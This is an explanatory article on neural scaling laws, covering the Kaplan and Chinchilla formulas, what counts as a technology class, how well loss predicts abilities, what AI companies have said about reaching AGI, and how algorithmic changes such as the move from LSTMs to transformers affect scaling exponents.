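# Scaling laws and whether today's AI technology will persist to artificial general intelligence

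## What do scaling laws measure, and what is a technology class?

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, training data or compute. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict how a larger model should perform. The best-known curves describe transformer language models. Some forecasters extrapolate these curves to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people across most cognitive work. But the first AGI may be a different kind of system, in which case it is unclear how much curves fitted to transformers can help predict when it will arrive.

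A neural network is a program built from many simple arithmetic units, and training adjusts the numbers in them, called parameters, to improve the program's outputs. The transformer, a network design from 2017, underlies nearly all large language models. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and combines information from all the earlier tokens in a passage to predict the next one. In pretraining, the first training stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model tries actions, such as writing out a solution to a maths problem, and training adjusts it according to the result's score. Test-time compute is computation used while a model answers, for example on a long chain of written reasoning.

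Loss measures a model's prediction error, so lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over every token in a text and measured in nats. A loss of 1.94 nats means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in seven. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and training compute is the total number of FLOPs in a training run.

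### From a power law to a floor

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, most of the team working at OpenAI. Where a single resource limited the model, the loss followed a power law in that resource:

L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076  L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095  L(C) = (C_c/C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters (excluding the embedding table that turns tokens into numbers), D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute used with the best model size and batch size. The constants N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13 parameters, D_c ≈ 5.4 × 10^13 tokens and C_c ≈ 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP) depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning. The scaling exponents determine how quickly the loss falls. Doubling the parameters multiplies the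 loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, and increasing compute tenfold multiplies it by about 0.89.

Each of these laws is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The line cannot continue forever, because the loss would approach zero and real text is never perfectly predictable. Kaplan and colleagues knew this, and also found that their formulas contradict one another at around 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take an order of magnitude. They concluded that the laws must break down by that point.

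Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. The team, at Google's laboratory DeepMind, trained over 400 transformers and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large the model and its data became. It should correspond to the inherent unpredictability of the text. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens, with a finite number of adjustment steps. The exponents α and β set how fast these penalties shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

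The rule C ≈ 6ND relates the formula's N parameters and D training tokens to training compute, C, measured in FLOP. For each token, computing the model's prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP, and working backwards to find the adjustments takes about 4 more. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the rule against a detailed count for six model sizes, and the two agreed to within about 10%.

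Chinchilla, the model built to test the result, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. With the published constants, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163, so the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. If compute grows tenfold and the increase is split evenly, size and data each grow by √10, to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The size penalty then falls to 0.056 and the data penalty to 0.118, which lowers the loss to about 1.86.

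Increasing compute tenfold has lowered the loss by just under 4%, and its distance from the floor by 29%. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that this distance might be the more meaningful measure, since even a small decrease in it could bring a significant gain in quality.

Nobody knows the floor very precisely. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again, giving E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The first fit was wrong because the fitting software stopped too early, as the original team confirmed, and rounding in the printed exponents added to the error. With the new constants, ten times the compute lowers the loss in the worked example from about 1.97 to about 1.92. The correction to the floor, about 0.12 nats, is larger than that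 gain.

### What the experimenters held fixed

Five conditions lie behind the 2022 fit:

- Architecture: every model was a dense transformer, in which all parameters work on every token.
- Data: the text came from DeepMind's own mixture of web pages, books, news and code, and no run went through the whole of it once.
- Objective: the models learned only to predict the next token.
- Optimiser: the algorithm that adjusts the parameters followed one standard procedure, with a step size that shrank on a timetable matched to the length of the run.
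- Range of compute: the main experiment used nine fixed budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

Some of these have had little effect when tested. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a different web corpus and on computer code, the best split of compute between model size and training data hardly changed. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth in their transformers by a factor of 40, and the loss changed by a few percent.

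Both teams studied transformers that predict text, but they reached different conclusions about how to use more compute. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both about equally. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier team's smaller models and partly to its use of one learning-rate schedule for all runs, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. Later analysis found that the main cause was how the teams measured model size. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which is a large share of a small model, and this biased their exponents. Schedules and tuning mattered less. Developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice until Chinchilla. Gopher, DeepMind's previous large model, had 280 billion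 parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat it on nearly every test with the same compute and a quarter of the parameters. The choice of which parameters to count therefore changed the measured scaling law, although the technology was the same, and helped misdirect some very expensive projects.

Chinchilla is also the best evidence that extrapolation can work. Its compute budget was about 190 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets, and it outperformed Gopher as predicted. But this compares only two large runs, with nothing in between, and Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curve in their data that the formula does not capture. *Skaling* (2026) gives a rough idea of the risk of extrapolating. On one collection of training runs, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation, but its error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error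 inside it.

If one of the five conditions changes, such as the architecture, the formula yields no prediction until someone fits it again. This does not imply that the new system would fail, because it might have the same exponents or better ones. How much architectures differ is a matter for experiment. The change would also not affect every term of the formula equally. E should depend on the text, so any predictor working on the same tokens would have the same minimum loss. A and α describe transformers of a given size, and B and β describe a way of learning from data. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that future models and training approaches should try to raise the exponents.

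A good theory would establish how widely the scaling laws apply. Kaplan and colleagues compared them to the ideal gas law, which holds for many gases regardless of what their molecules are like. If the comparison is right, the laws could still hold for architectures that replace the transformer. But they also acknowledged that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, which made it hard to tell when to trust them. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it was still unclear five years later why cross-entropy loss falls as a power law.

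A scaling law predicts loss, but AGI is a matter of abilities, so a forecast of AGI also needs a relation between loss and abilities, which the scaling law does not supply. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss may hide changes in ability that look abrupt, much as steady economic growth does not show which inventions produced it.

### Four widths of technology class

A technology class is the group of systems that someone thinks a trend applies to. People arguing about AGI switch between at least four such classes, often without saying so.

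| Technology class | What belongs to it | A change that would leave it |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining recipe | Transformers that share an objective, a data mixture and a training procedure | A new data mixture or optimiser |
| Transformer language models with reinforcement learning and test-time compute | Today's chatbots, reasoning models and agents | A language model with no transformer at its core |
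| Deep learning on digital chips | Any many-layered neural network on conventional processors | Analog or brain-like hardware, or a learner that is not a neural network |
| Any learning method that improves with compute | All of these, plus methods that nobody has invented yet | Hand-written rules, or a learner that more compute does not help |

The Kaplan and Hoffmann laws each describe a single pretraining recipe. The evidence is strongest for this class of technology, with hundreds of controlled runs and a formula that tests can prove wrong. But the industry has partly moved beyond it. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), reports that later training stages, often reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to match and overtake general pretraining in compute. Test-time scaling had already become widespread among developers,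 according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers judge later training stages and test-time scaling by success at tasks. L(N, D) has no term for either, so a trend for today's language models as they actually work needs separate measurements.

For deep learning as a whole, the usual trend is in efficiency. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year. The factor by which a better method reduces the compute needed for the same performance is called its compute-equivalent gain. They multiply this trend by a 1.5-fold yearly improvement in hardware performance per dollar and a 2.5-fold yearly growth in investment, and round the product down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Forecasters often feed such a figure into a scaling law. This combines two different technology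 classes, because the law holds the method fixed while the efficiency trend exists only because people keep changing it. The combination may well be sound, especially if most of the gain comes from many small changes, as Genewein and colleagues believe, but it already assumes a steady supply of new methods.

Scaling laws also leave hardware implicit. Lu (2026) argues in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that the compute in a scaling law is best read as "logical compute", a count of operations that doesn't specify which machine performs them or how efficiently. On that reading, a new kind of digital chip changes the resources needed to perform a given number of operations but not the law itself. This is harder to apply to analog hardware, which may not perform countable operations of the same sort.

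The widest class, any learning method that improves with compute, will almost certainly include the first AGI, so a claim about it predicts very little. Its members share no formula and often no measure of performance. The main argument for expecting AGI from this class comes from Richard Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson", which holds that methods that can use more computation eventually win. Genewein and colleagues partly agree but object that brute-force search with more compute fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more cleverly. If they are right, the date of the first AGI depends on when someone finds the methods as well as on compute, even in this class.

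A common mistake is to switch technology classes partway through an argument. For example, a forecaster cites the smooth Kaplan curve as evidence that progress is predictable. When a critic objects that transformers may lack something essential, the forecaster replies that researchers will then invent a better architecture. That may be true, but a curve fitted to transformers is not evidence for it.

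### Evolutions and shifts

Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current AI paradigm from paradigm shifts. They describe the current paradigm as supervised pretraining of large transformers on human-generated data, followed by several stages of fine-tuning, after which the model's parameters are frozen. Test-time reasoning, document retrieval and tool use then improve its performance. An evolution extends this paradigm, for example with near-unlimited context, continual learning (a model that goes on learning after release) or training for robust decisions in interactive settings. A paradigm shift is a larger change, such as a completely new architecture or optimisation procedure, or a move to analog or brain-like hardware. They argue that evolutions are foreseeable and that some will be necessary for AGI. They consider paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict, and likely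 to come once the present approach reaches its limits.

The line between evolutions and shifts is useful but blurred. Part of their test for an evolution is that a very large research community already works on the topic at the frontier, which describes researchers rather than the technology and could change in a year. They discuss Mamba, a sequence architecture without the transformer's attention mechanism, under evolutions, although they count completely novel architectures as shifts. They discuss world models, which are internal simulations of how an environment behaves, under both.

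Whether the technology has shifted to a new class is a separate question from whether a scaling law still holds, and both need evidence. Adding reinforcement learning was an evolution of the existing technology by any reasonable standard, but the pretraining formula doesn't describe its effects. A new architecture trained on the same text could be a shift to a new class and still follow a power law in the same loss, perhaps with different constants.

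### Which AGI?

AGI is no better defined than "technology class". Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. A system with a serious weakness could in principle still qualify, provided the weakness keeps it below that level on only a minority of tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues set a stricter test in *A Definition of AGI* (2025): the system must match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapt the test batteries that psychologists use on people, which cover separate abilities such as reading and writing, speed and memory. A severe weakness in any one ability is enough to fail. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fail because, although they are strong on tasks that depend on knowledge, they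 are very weak at storing long-term memories. If more pretraining never fixes that weakness, today's technology could meet the median-human standard for AGI but not this one.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a third proposal, which drops the comparison with people. It contends that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and would measure intelligence by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. That is close to sample efficiency, meaning how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger transformers need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, but they measured learning during pretraining, on more of the same text. Even an accurate forecast of pretraining loss does not establish how fast a finished model with frozen parameters can pick up an unfamiliar task.

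## Do AI companies assume that today's technology will lead to AGI?

A forecast that begins with a scaling law and ends with a date for AGI depends on four premises:

- The loss goes on falling along the fitted curve.
- A low enough loss brings the abilities that AGI requires.
- Developers can supply the compute and data that the curve calls for.
- No different technology gets there first.

Scaling laws predict only how loss falls, and only for the training recipe used to fit them. The formula takes model size and training data as inputs, so it cannot show whether developers can build models that large or find that much data. Genewein and colleagues, for example, cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade, although they think data from simulations and real-world interaction might replace it.

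The forecast could be too early or too late, depending on which premise is wrong. If the resources run out, or if low loss doesn't produce the abilities, AGI will arrive later than the curve suggests or by another route. If a rival technology reaches AGI first, it will arrive earlier. Someone who accepts every premise except the absence of a rival can therefore still use the forecast date as an upper limit.

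### How well does loss predict abilities?

A model's loss is calculated over many tokens, and very few of them test any given skill. A model could learn to add long numbers with almost no change in its loss, because sums are rare in ordinary writing. Researchers have therefore had to measure separately how loss relates to task performance.

Early results made the relation look erratic. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance while larger ones suddenly did much better. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. For example, a test might give a mark for a ten-token answer only if every token is right. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its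 chance of earning the mark rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, which looks like a jump. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match.

Genewein and colleagues accept that at least some of the jumps may be artifacts of this kind. Even so, someone who wants a working program needs the whole program to be right, so a forecaster still has to know how the success rate on that task rises, and from what starting point.

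Under controlled conditions, loss predicts a model's abilities well. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compared transformers of different sizes trained on different amounts of data, and found that models with the same loss performed about equally well on a range of tasks. On several tests of knowledge and mathematics, models performed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. But these models all shared the same training text, tokenization and architecture. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) varied the training procedure and found that models with the same loss could perform differently. The relation between loss and ability therefore seems to depend on the training recipe, much as the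 scaling law does. Researchers also learn of a threshold such as 2.2 only after a model has crossed it.

Some teams have used the relation to make real predictions. Gadre, Smyrnis, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models and fitted

Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Err is the average error over a set of tasks, L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. As the loss falls, the exponential term grows and the error shrinks. They used this formula to predict the average error of two larger models from experiments that used 20 times less compute. Meta extrapolated much further, over four orders of magnitude of compute, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its researchers first predicted how much probability their flagship model would give to the correct answers on a set of school science questions, and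 then converted that into a share of questions answered correctly. The prediction was only slightly too low.

Performance on a single task is harder to predict than average performance across many tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Small, seemingly unimportant changes to the experimental setting could completely change the trend. An average over many tasks hides this, because tasks that improve early offset tasks that improve late or not at all.

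Predictions of averages are therefore useful for the median-human standard of AGI but are little help with the stricter definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, which a model fails if it has a single severe weakness. The successful predictions concern short tests that already existed and models that differed mainly in scale. No one has published a loss at which a model should begin to succeed at work that takes a person months.

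### What the companies wrote up to 2025

OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration of predictable scaling in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before the training run finished, its researchers accurately predicted the model's final loss on a body of in-house code that was not in the training data. They fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the irreducible loss, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

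They also forecast an ability, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often it would write correct short programs on part of a standard coding test. The forecast was good for most levels of difficulty, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. Another task checks whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it happened to turn out. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The researchers acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. They were forecasting one model from smaller ones built by the same methods, and did not extend the curve to AGI.

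In his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that deep learning "got predictably better with scale" and that superintelligence might arrive within a few thousand days. Lockwood, in notes of the same title, takes the essay as indirect support for using scaling laws to predict when language models will meet some definition of AGI. That reading depends on the link between loss and abilities, which Altman's sentence about deep learning does not establish.

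Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a more careful account in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He separated three processes:

- Developers move along a curve when they spend more on training. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million might solve 20% of important coding tasks, one that costs $10 million might solve 40%, and one that costs $100 million might solve 60%.
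- They shift the curve when they find a more efficient method, such as an adjustment to the transformer or a better way to run it on the hardware. He guessed that such improvements were worth about a fourfold increase in compute each year.
- From time to time they change what they scale. Until 2023 it was mainly pretraining. In 2024 developers began to scale reinforcement learning that teaches models to produce long chains of reasoning.

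Amodei then forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expects the recipe to change, so his argument does not depend on a single one. But his curve is not a scaling law in the strict sense. Its vertical axis shows the share of coding tasks solved rather than loss, so it leaves out the step from loss to ability. His evidence that researchers will keep finding new things to scale is that they had just found one. What he calls a shift of paradigm is also only an "evolution" as Genewein and colleagues define the term.

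About two weeks later, Altman published *Three Observations*. His first observation was that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it (reprinted in PC Gamer's *In a mere decade everyone on earth will be capable of accomplishing*). He named training compute, data and test-time compute as the main resources, and said the scaling laws behind this relationship were accurate over many orders of magnitude.

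A logarithm does not follow from a scaling law without a further assumption. Let the loss L approach its floor E according to

L − E = aC^(−b)

and define intelligence as I = −k·ln(L − E). Then

I = kb·ln C − k·ln a

and every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, kb·ln 10, to intelligence. The loss behaves quite differently. With the published Chinchilla constants, three successive tenfold increases in compute from Chinchilla's own size lower it by about 0.072, 0.051 and 0.036 nats. Altman's rule fits the scaling law only if each equal percentage cut in the remaining distance to the floor counts as an equal step in intelligence. That may be a reasonable unit, but nothing in the law recommends it.

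Even by Altman's account, spending has to grow exponentially for intelligence to grow steadily, but he argued that the economic value of those steady gains rises faster than exponentially. Genewein and colleagues observe that AI progress would be slow if returns diminished in the way Altman describes, and much faster if new capabilities grew in proportion to effective compute. They do not claim to know which is right.

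Altman's remaining observation, which Willison (2025) quotes, was that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He added that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, which is considerably faster. But making today's abilities cheaper is different from acquiring new ones, as Genewein and colleagues make explicit. If the compute cost of a fixed workload falls fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost a little under $1,000 in ten years, and this would transform much cognitive work even if the best models stopped improving. A company can therefore expect enormous growth without assuming that its current technology will become AGI.

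Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) explicitly bases its safety plan partly on the assumption that the current paradigm will continue, and gives arguments for that assumption. The company had a practical reason to be explicit, because methods for supervising one kind of system may not work on another. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 407*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, highlighted several of the paper's other assumptions: that AI may exceed human intelligence, that very powerful systems could arrive by 2030, that AI may automate AI research, and that development will be "locally continuous", without huge jumps between one system and the next. That continuity would be harder to count on if a wholly new architecture replaced the transformer.

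Google (2025) defined AGI in its announcement of the paper as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and wrote that AGI could arrive within the coming years. The paper's safety plan covers systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The assumption that today's technology will lead to AGI therefore had to hold for systems well above the median human.

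*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Hassabis listed continual learning and world models among the missing pieces. In an earlier interview quoted in the post, he also mentioned reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory, and complained that current systems were strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others. His view is consistent with his colleagues' assumption only if the current paradigm is broad enough to include whatever supplies those pieces.

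### What changed in 2026

In a talk in March 2026, Altman said he would bet that there is "another new architecture to find". He expected it to bring as large a gain as the transformer brought over LSTMs, the recurrent networks that language researchers used before it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that scaling alone will not produce AGI, treated the remark as a surrender. His post *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes it and contrasts it with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI as people usually understand the term.

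Marcus's headline goes further than the quoted words, because Altman bet that a much better architecture exists but did not say that AGI needs one. Someone could believe that transformers would eventually reach AGI and that something else will get there sooner, just as someone in 2016 could have believed that LSTMs would keep improving even if a better architecture was coming. The remark undermines the premise that no different technology will reach AGI first, but it does not affect the link between loss and abilities. Marcus's point about the change of tone is better supported, since Altman's company had been confident of its route and he was now advising people to look for another.

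According to Marcus, Altman also suggested using AI to help with the search. Today's technology could then lead to AGI by helping researchers invent its successor, without becoming AGI itself. The usual argument about transformers tends to miss this possibility. Genewein and colleagues treat it as one form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems produce better architectures, training algorithms and chip designs for the next generation. They note that existing models already speed up some research by writing code. They also warn that the process could stall if nobody can evaluate the results fast enough, and that researchers working at digital speed would still have to wait for large experiments to finish.

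Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) extrapolates from the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It reported that this length was doubling roughly every four months. If the trend holds, systems could manage tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. This extrapolation doesn't assume a particular architecture. The trend includes models that different teams built by different methods, and a model that wasn't a transformer could be added to it. An objection to any one design therefore doesn't undermine the forecast, but the forecast also lacks the support of controlled experiments, because nobody held the method fixed while the trend was forming.

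Researchers at Google DeepMind now make the clearest distinction between today's recipe and what AGI would require. Genewein and colleagues report "relatively broad consensus" that this recipe, which leaves the model's parameters frozen after training, is insufficient for human-level AGI. They cite no survey, so this is best read as the judgement of fourteen well-placed researchers about their own field, but it still matters that people at a leading developer have said it publicly.

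The same work also gives a theoretical reason to expect a great deal from the current paradigm. The argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones and updates the weights as observations arrive. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Most of the difficulty in building such an agent lies in its predictor, and a network trained to minimise prediction loss on sufficiently broad data could, in principle, approximate the ideal predictor. Pretraining on internet text would then be a limited version of the same process, and planning and search at test time would supply the rest of the agent.

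If that argument works, it explains why lower loss should bring general ability, which the fitted curves do not. But it works only in the limit. No computer can run AIXI, and the compute needed for brute-force approximations grows very rapidly with each further step in intelligence. The argument also assumes that the network can represent a good enough predictor and that training will find it. Finally, the ideal agent never stops learning, while a finished language model has frozen parameters. Genewein and colleagues accept that the ideal agent should be compared with the whole training process rather than the finished model, and they call their arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

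They conclude that the current AI paradigm could perhaps be pushed as far as superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle. They also report a consensus that today's recipe is insufficient. These claims can both be true because the first covers a broader set of methods. It includes continual learning and agents built around world models, while the second leaves these out and lists continual learning among the missing ingredients.

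In November Tim Genewein, the lead author, returned to the question in *What comes after AGI?* (2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays from Google DeepMind. It lists paradigm shifts as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with further scaling, better coordination among agents and recursive self-improvement. According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a summary on the Russian technology site iXBT, Genewein writes that current models remain limited in continual learning, modelling the world, making decisions and forming fundamentally new concepts. Researchers agree that something is missing, but not on whether they can remove these limits by developing existing architectures or will need new ones. Several prominent researchers think the transformer must be replaced and have left large companies to build alternatives.

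### Who assumes what

In these statements, none of the three companies argues that scaling up the present recipe without other changes will produce AGI. OpenAI's published predictions concern one recipe, while its chief executive's forecasts concern anything that improves with resources. Anthropic has relied on a broad trend, which Amodei explained as a series of changes in method and which the company later extrapolated without naming a method. Of the three, only Google DeepMind has had its researchers state and defend the assumption that the paradigm will continue, and they have since published the clearest statement that it must be extended.

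| Company and statement | Technology class it covers | Position on whether that class reaches AGI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 report, 2023 | One pretraining recipe | Silent |
| OpenAI, Altman's *Three Observations*, 2025 | Any model that improves with training compute, data and test-time compute | Stated, with little argument |
| OpenAI, Altman's remark quoted by Marcus, 2026 | An architecture that nobody has found yet | Silent on whether AGI needs it |
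| Anthropic, Amodei on DeepSeek, 2025 | Deep learning, with changes in what developers scale | Argued from the recent record |
| Anthropic, *When AI builds itself*, 2026 | Whatever systems continue the trend | Silent on architecture |
| Google DeepMind, safety paper, 2025 | The current paradigm | Stated as an assumption and argued |
| Google DeepMind, Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | The present recipe, and the same recipe with continual learning and world models | Recipe insufficient; extended version possibly sufficient |

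All three companies raise money on the expectation of AGI, so they have a reason to sound confident about their route to it. They have less reason to list publicly what their models cannot do, so Google DeepMind's admissions probably deserve more weight than any of the three companies' assurances.

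## Do scaling laws still hold when the architecture changes?

In the cases researchers have measured, the loss still follows a power law after the architecture changes, but with different constants. A new method may lower the reducible loss by the same proportion at every scale, which leaves the scaling exponent unchanged, or it may change the exponent. A uniform reduction is easy to allow for because, if compute grows steadily, it moves the forecast date by a fixed number of months. If the exponent changes, the old curve becomes less accurate the further someone extends it.

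### How an advantage can grow with compute

Suppose two methods learn from the same text, so that they share the irreducible loss E. The rest of the loss falls with training compute C as

old method: L − E = aC^(−α)
new method: L − E = bC^(−β)

(Here α and β are exponents on compute, whereas in the Chinchilla formula they apply to model size and data.) If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, the new one reaches it with a different amount, C′, where

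b(C′)^(−β) = aC^(−α)

Solving for C′ gives C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β). The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two budgets:

G(C) = C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

When the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is a constant, (a/b)^(1/α), so a researcher could measure it on a small training run and apply it to a large one. When β is larger than α, the gain grows with C for as long as both laws hold. When β is smaller, the gain shrinks as C grows, and the new method eventually does worse than the old one.

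In a hypothetical example, the old method has an exponent α of 0.05, the new one has an exponent β of 0.06, and the two perform equally at 10^21 FLOP. Then 1 − α/β is 1/6, so each thousandfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by 1000^(1/6), or about 3.2. In a test at 10^18 FLOP, the new method needs 3.2 times as much compute to match the old one, and with equal compute its reducible loss is 7% higher. Most researchers would drop it at that point. But at 10^24 FLOP it needs 3.2 times less compute than the old method, and at 10^27 FLOP it needs ten times less.

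Testing at two sizes would help, because the disadvantage should shrink between them. But the gain changes by a factor of only about 1.5 over a tenfold range of compute, and a badly chosen learning rate can easily hide a change that small.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for both kinds of improvement in the recent history of language models. They began with ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They swapped older components into a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

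The gains were small. Rescaling the signals inside a network (normalisation) before each block of computation instead of afterwards gave a gain of a factor of 1.87. Using AdamW, the usual optimiser, instead of plain gradient descent gave a factor of 1.67. A newer way of marking the order of the tokens gave 1.44, and a newer activation function, the simple curve that each unit applies to its input, gave 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

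These gains also did not multiply. Based on separate measurements of each component, reverting four at once to approximate a 2017 transformer should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the reduction was only a factor of 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component works worse among modern ones than it did in its original setting. If so, studies that test improvements one by one and multiply the results overstate progress.

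They then trained three families of models at a range of sizes: the modern transformer, the "retro" transformer with those four components reverted, and a pre-2017 LSTM. All three used the same web text and tokenizer, and each had its own learning-rate search. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats, the fitted exponents on compute were 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

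So the post-2017 changes had almost no effect on the exponent. By the formula above, a thousandfold rise in compute would increase the modern transformer's advantage over the retro one by only about a third, while its advantage over the LSTM would grow about sevenfold. This growth had already begun in the runs, where the modern transformer went from 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29 times as efficient at 2.5.

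To explain progress up to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute budget of a notable model that year. The total gain over an LSTM comes to about 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, scaled as Kaplan and colleagues advised | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla's split between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
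| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. On this scale, the first two changes make up 88% of the total, and both matter more as compute grows.

The Chinchilla correction isn't a change of architecture. Gundlach and colleagues also calculated its gain rather than measuring it, assuming that the Chinchilla formula is correct and that developers had followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice. That leaves one change of architecture, which may account for most of the progress in eleven years, but we can't tell from one case how often such changes occur.

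The 3,360-fold figure is very uncertain. The largest transformer in the scaling runs had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. By the 6ND rule, the biggest runs used around 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a factor of roughly 100,000 in compute. When the team changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction and held the other constants fixed, the total ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold.

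That test is harsher than necessary because changing an exponent alone pivots the line around 1 FLOP of compute, so the line no longer passes through the measured points. When the team held the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the same changes gave a range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in both tests.

Tuning is another weakness. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for large transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues checked that a one-layer LSTM beat a two-layer one at every size, but they acknowledge that an untried combination of settings might narrow the gap with transformers or even change the exponent.

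### How fast do methods improve?

Gundlach and colleagues were partly trying to explain an earlier estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed hundreds of published models and estimated that better methods had cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold for Ho and colleagues, and leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data, better tokenizers or an error in the LSTM's exponent could account for that.

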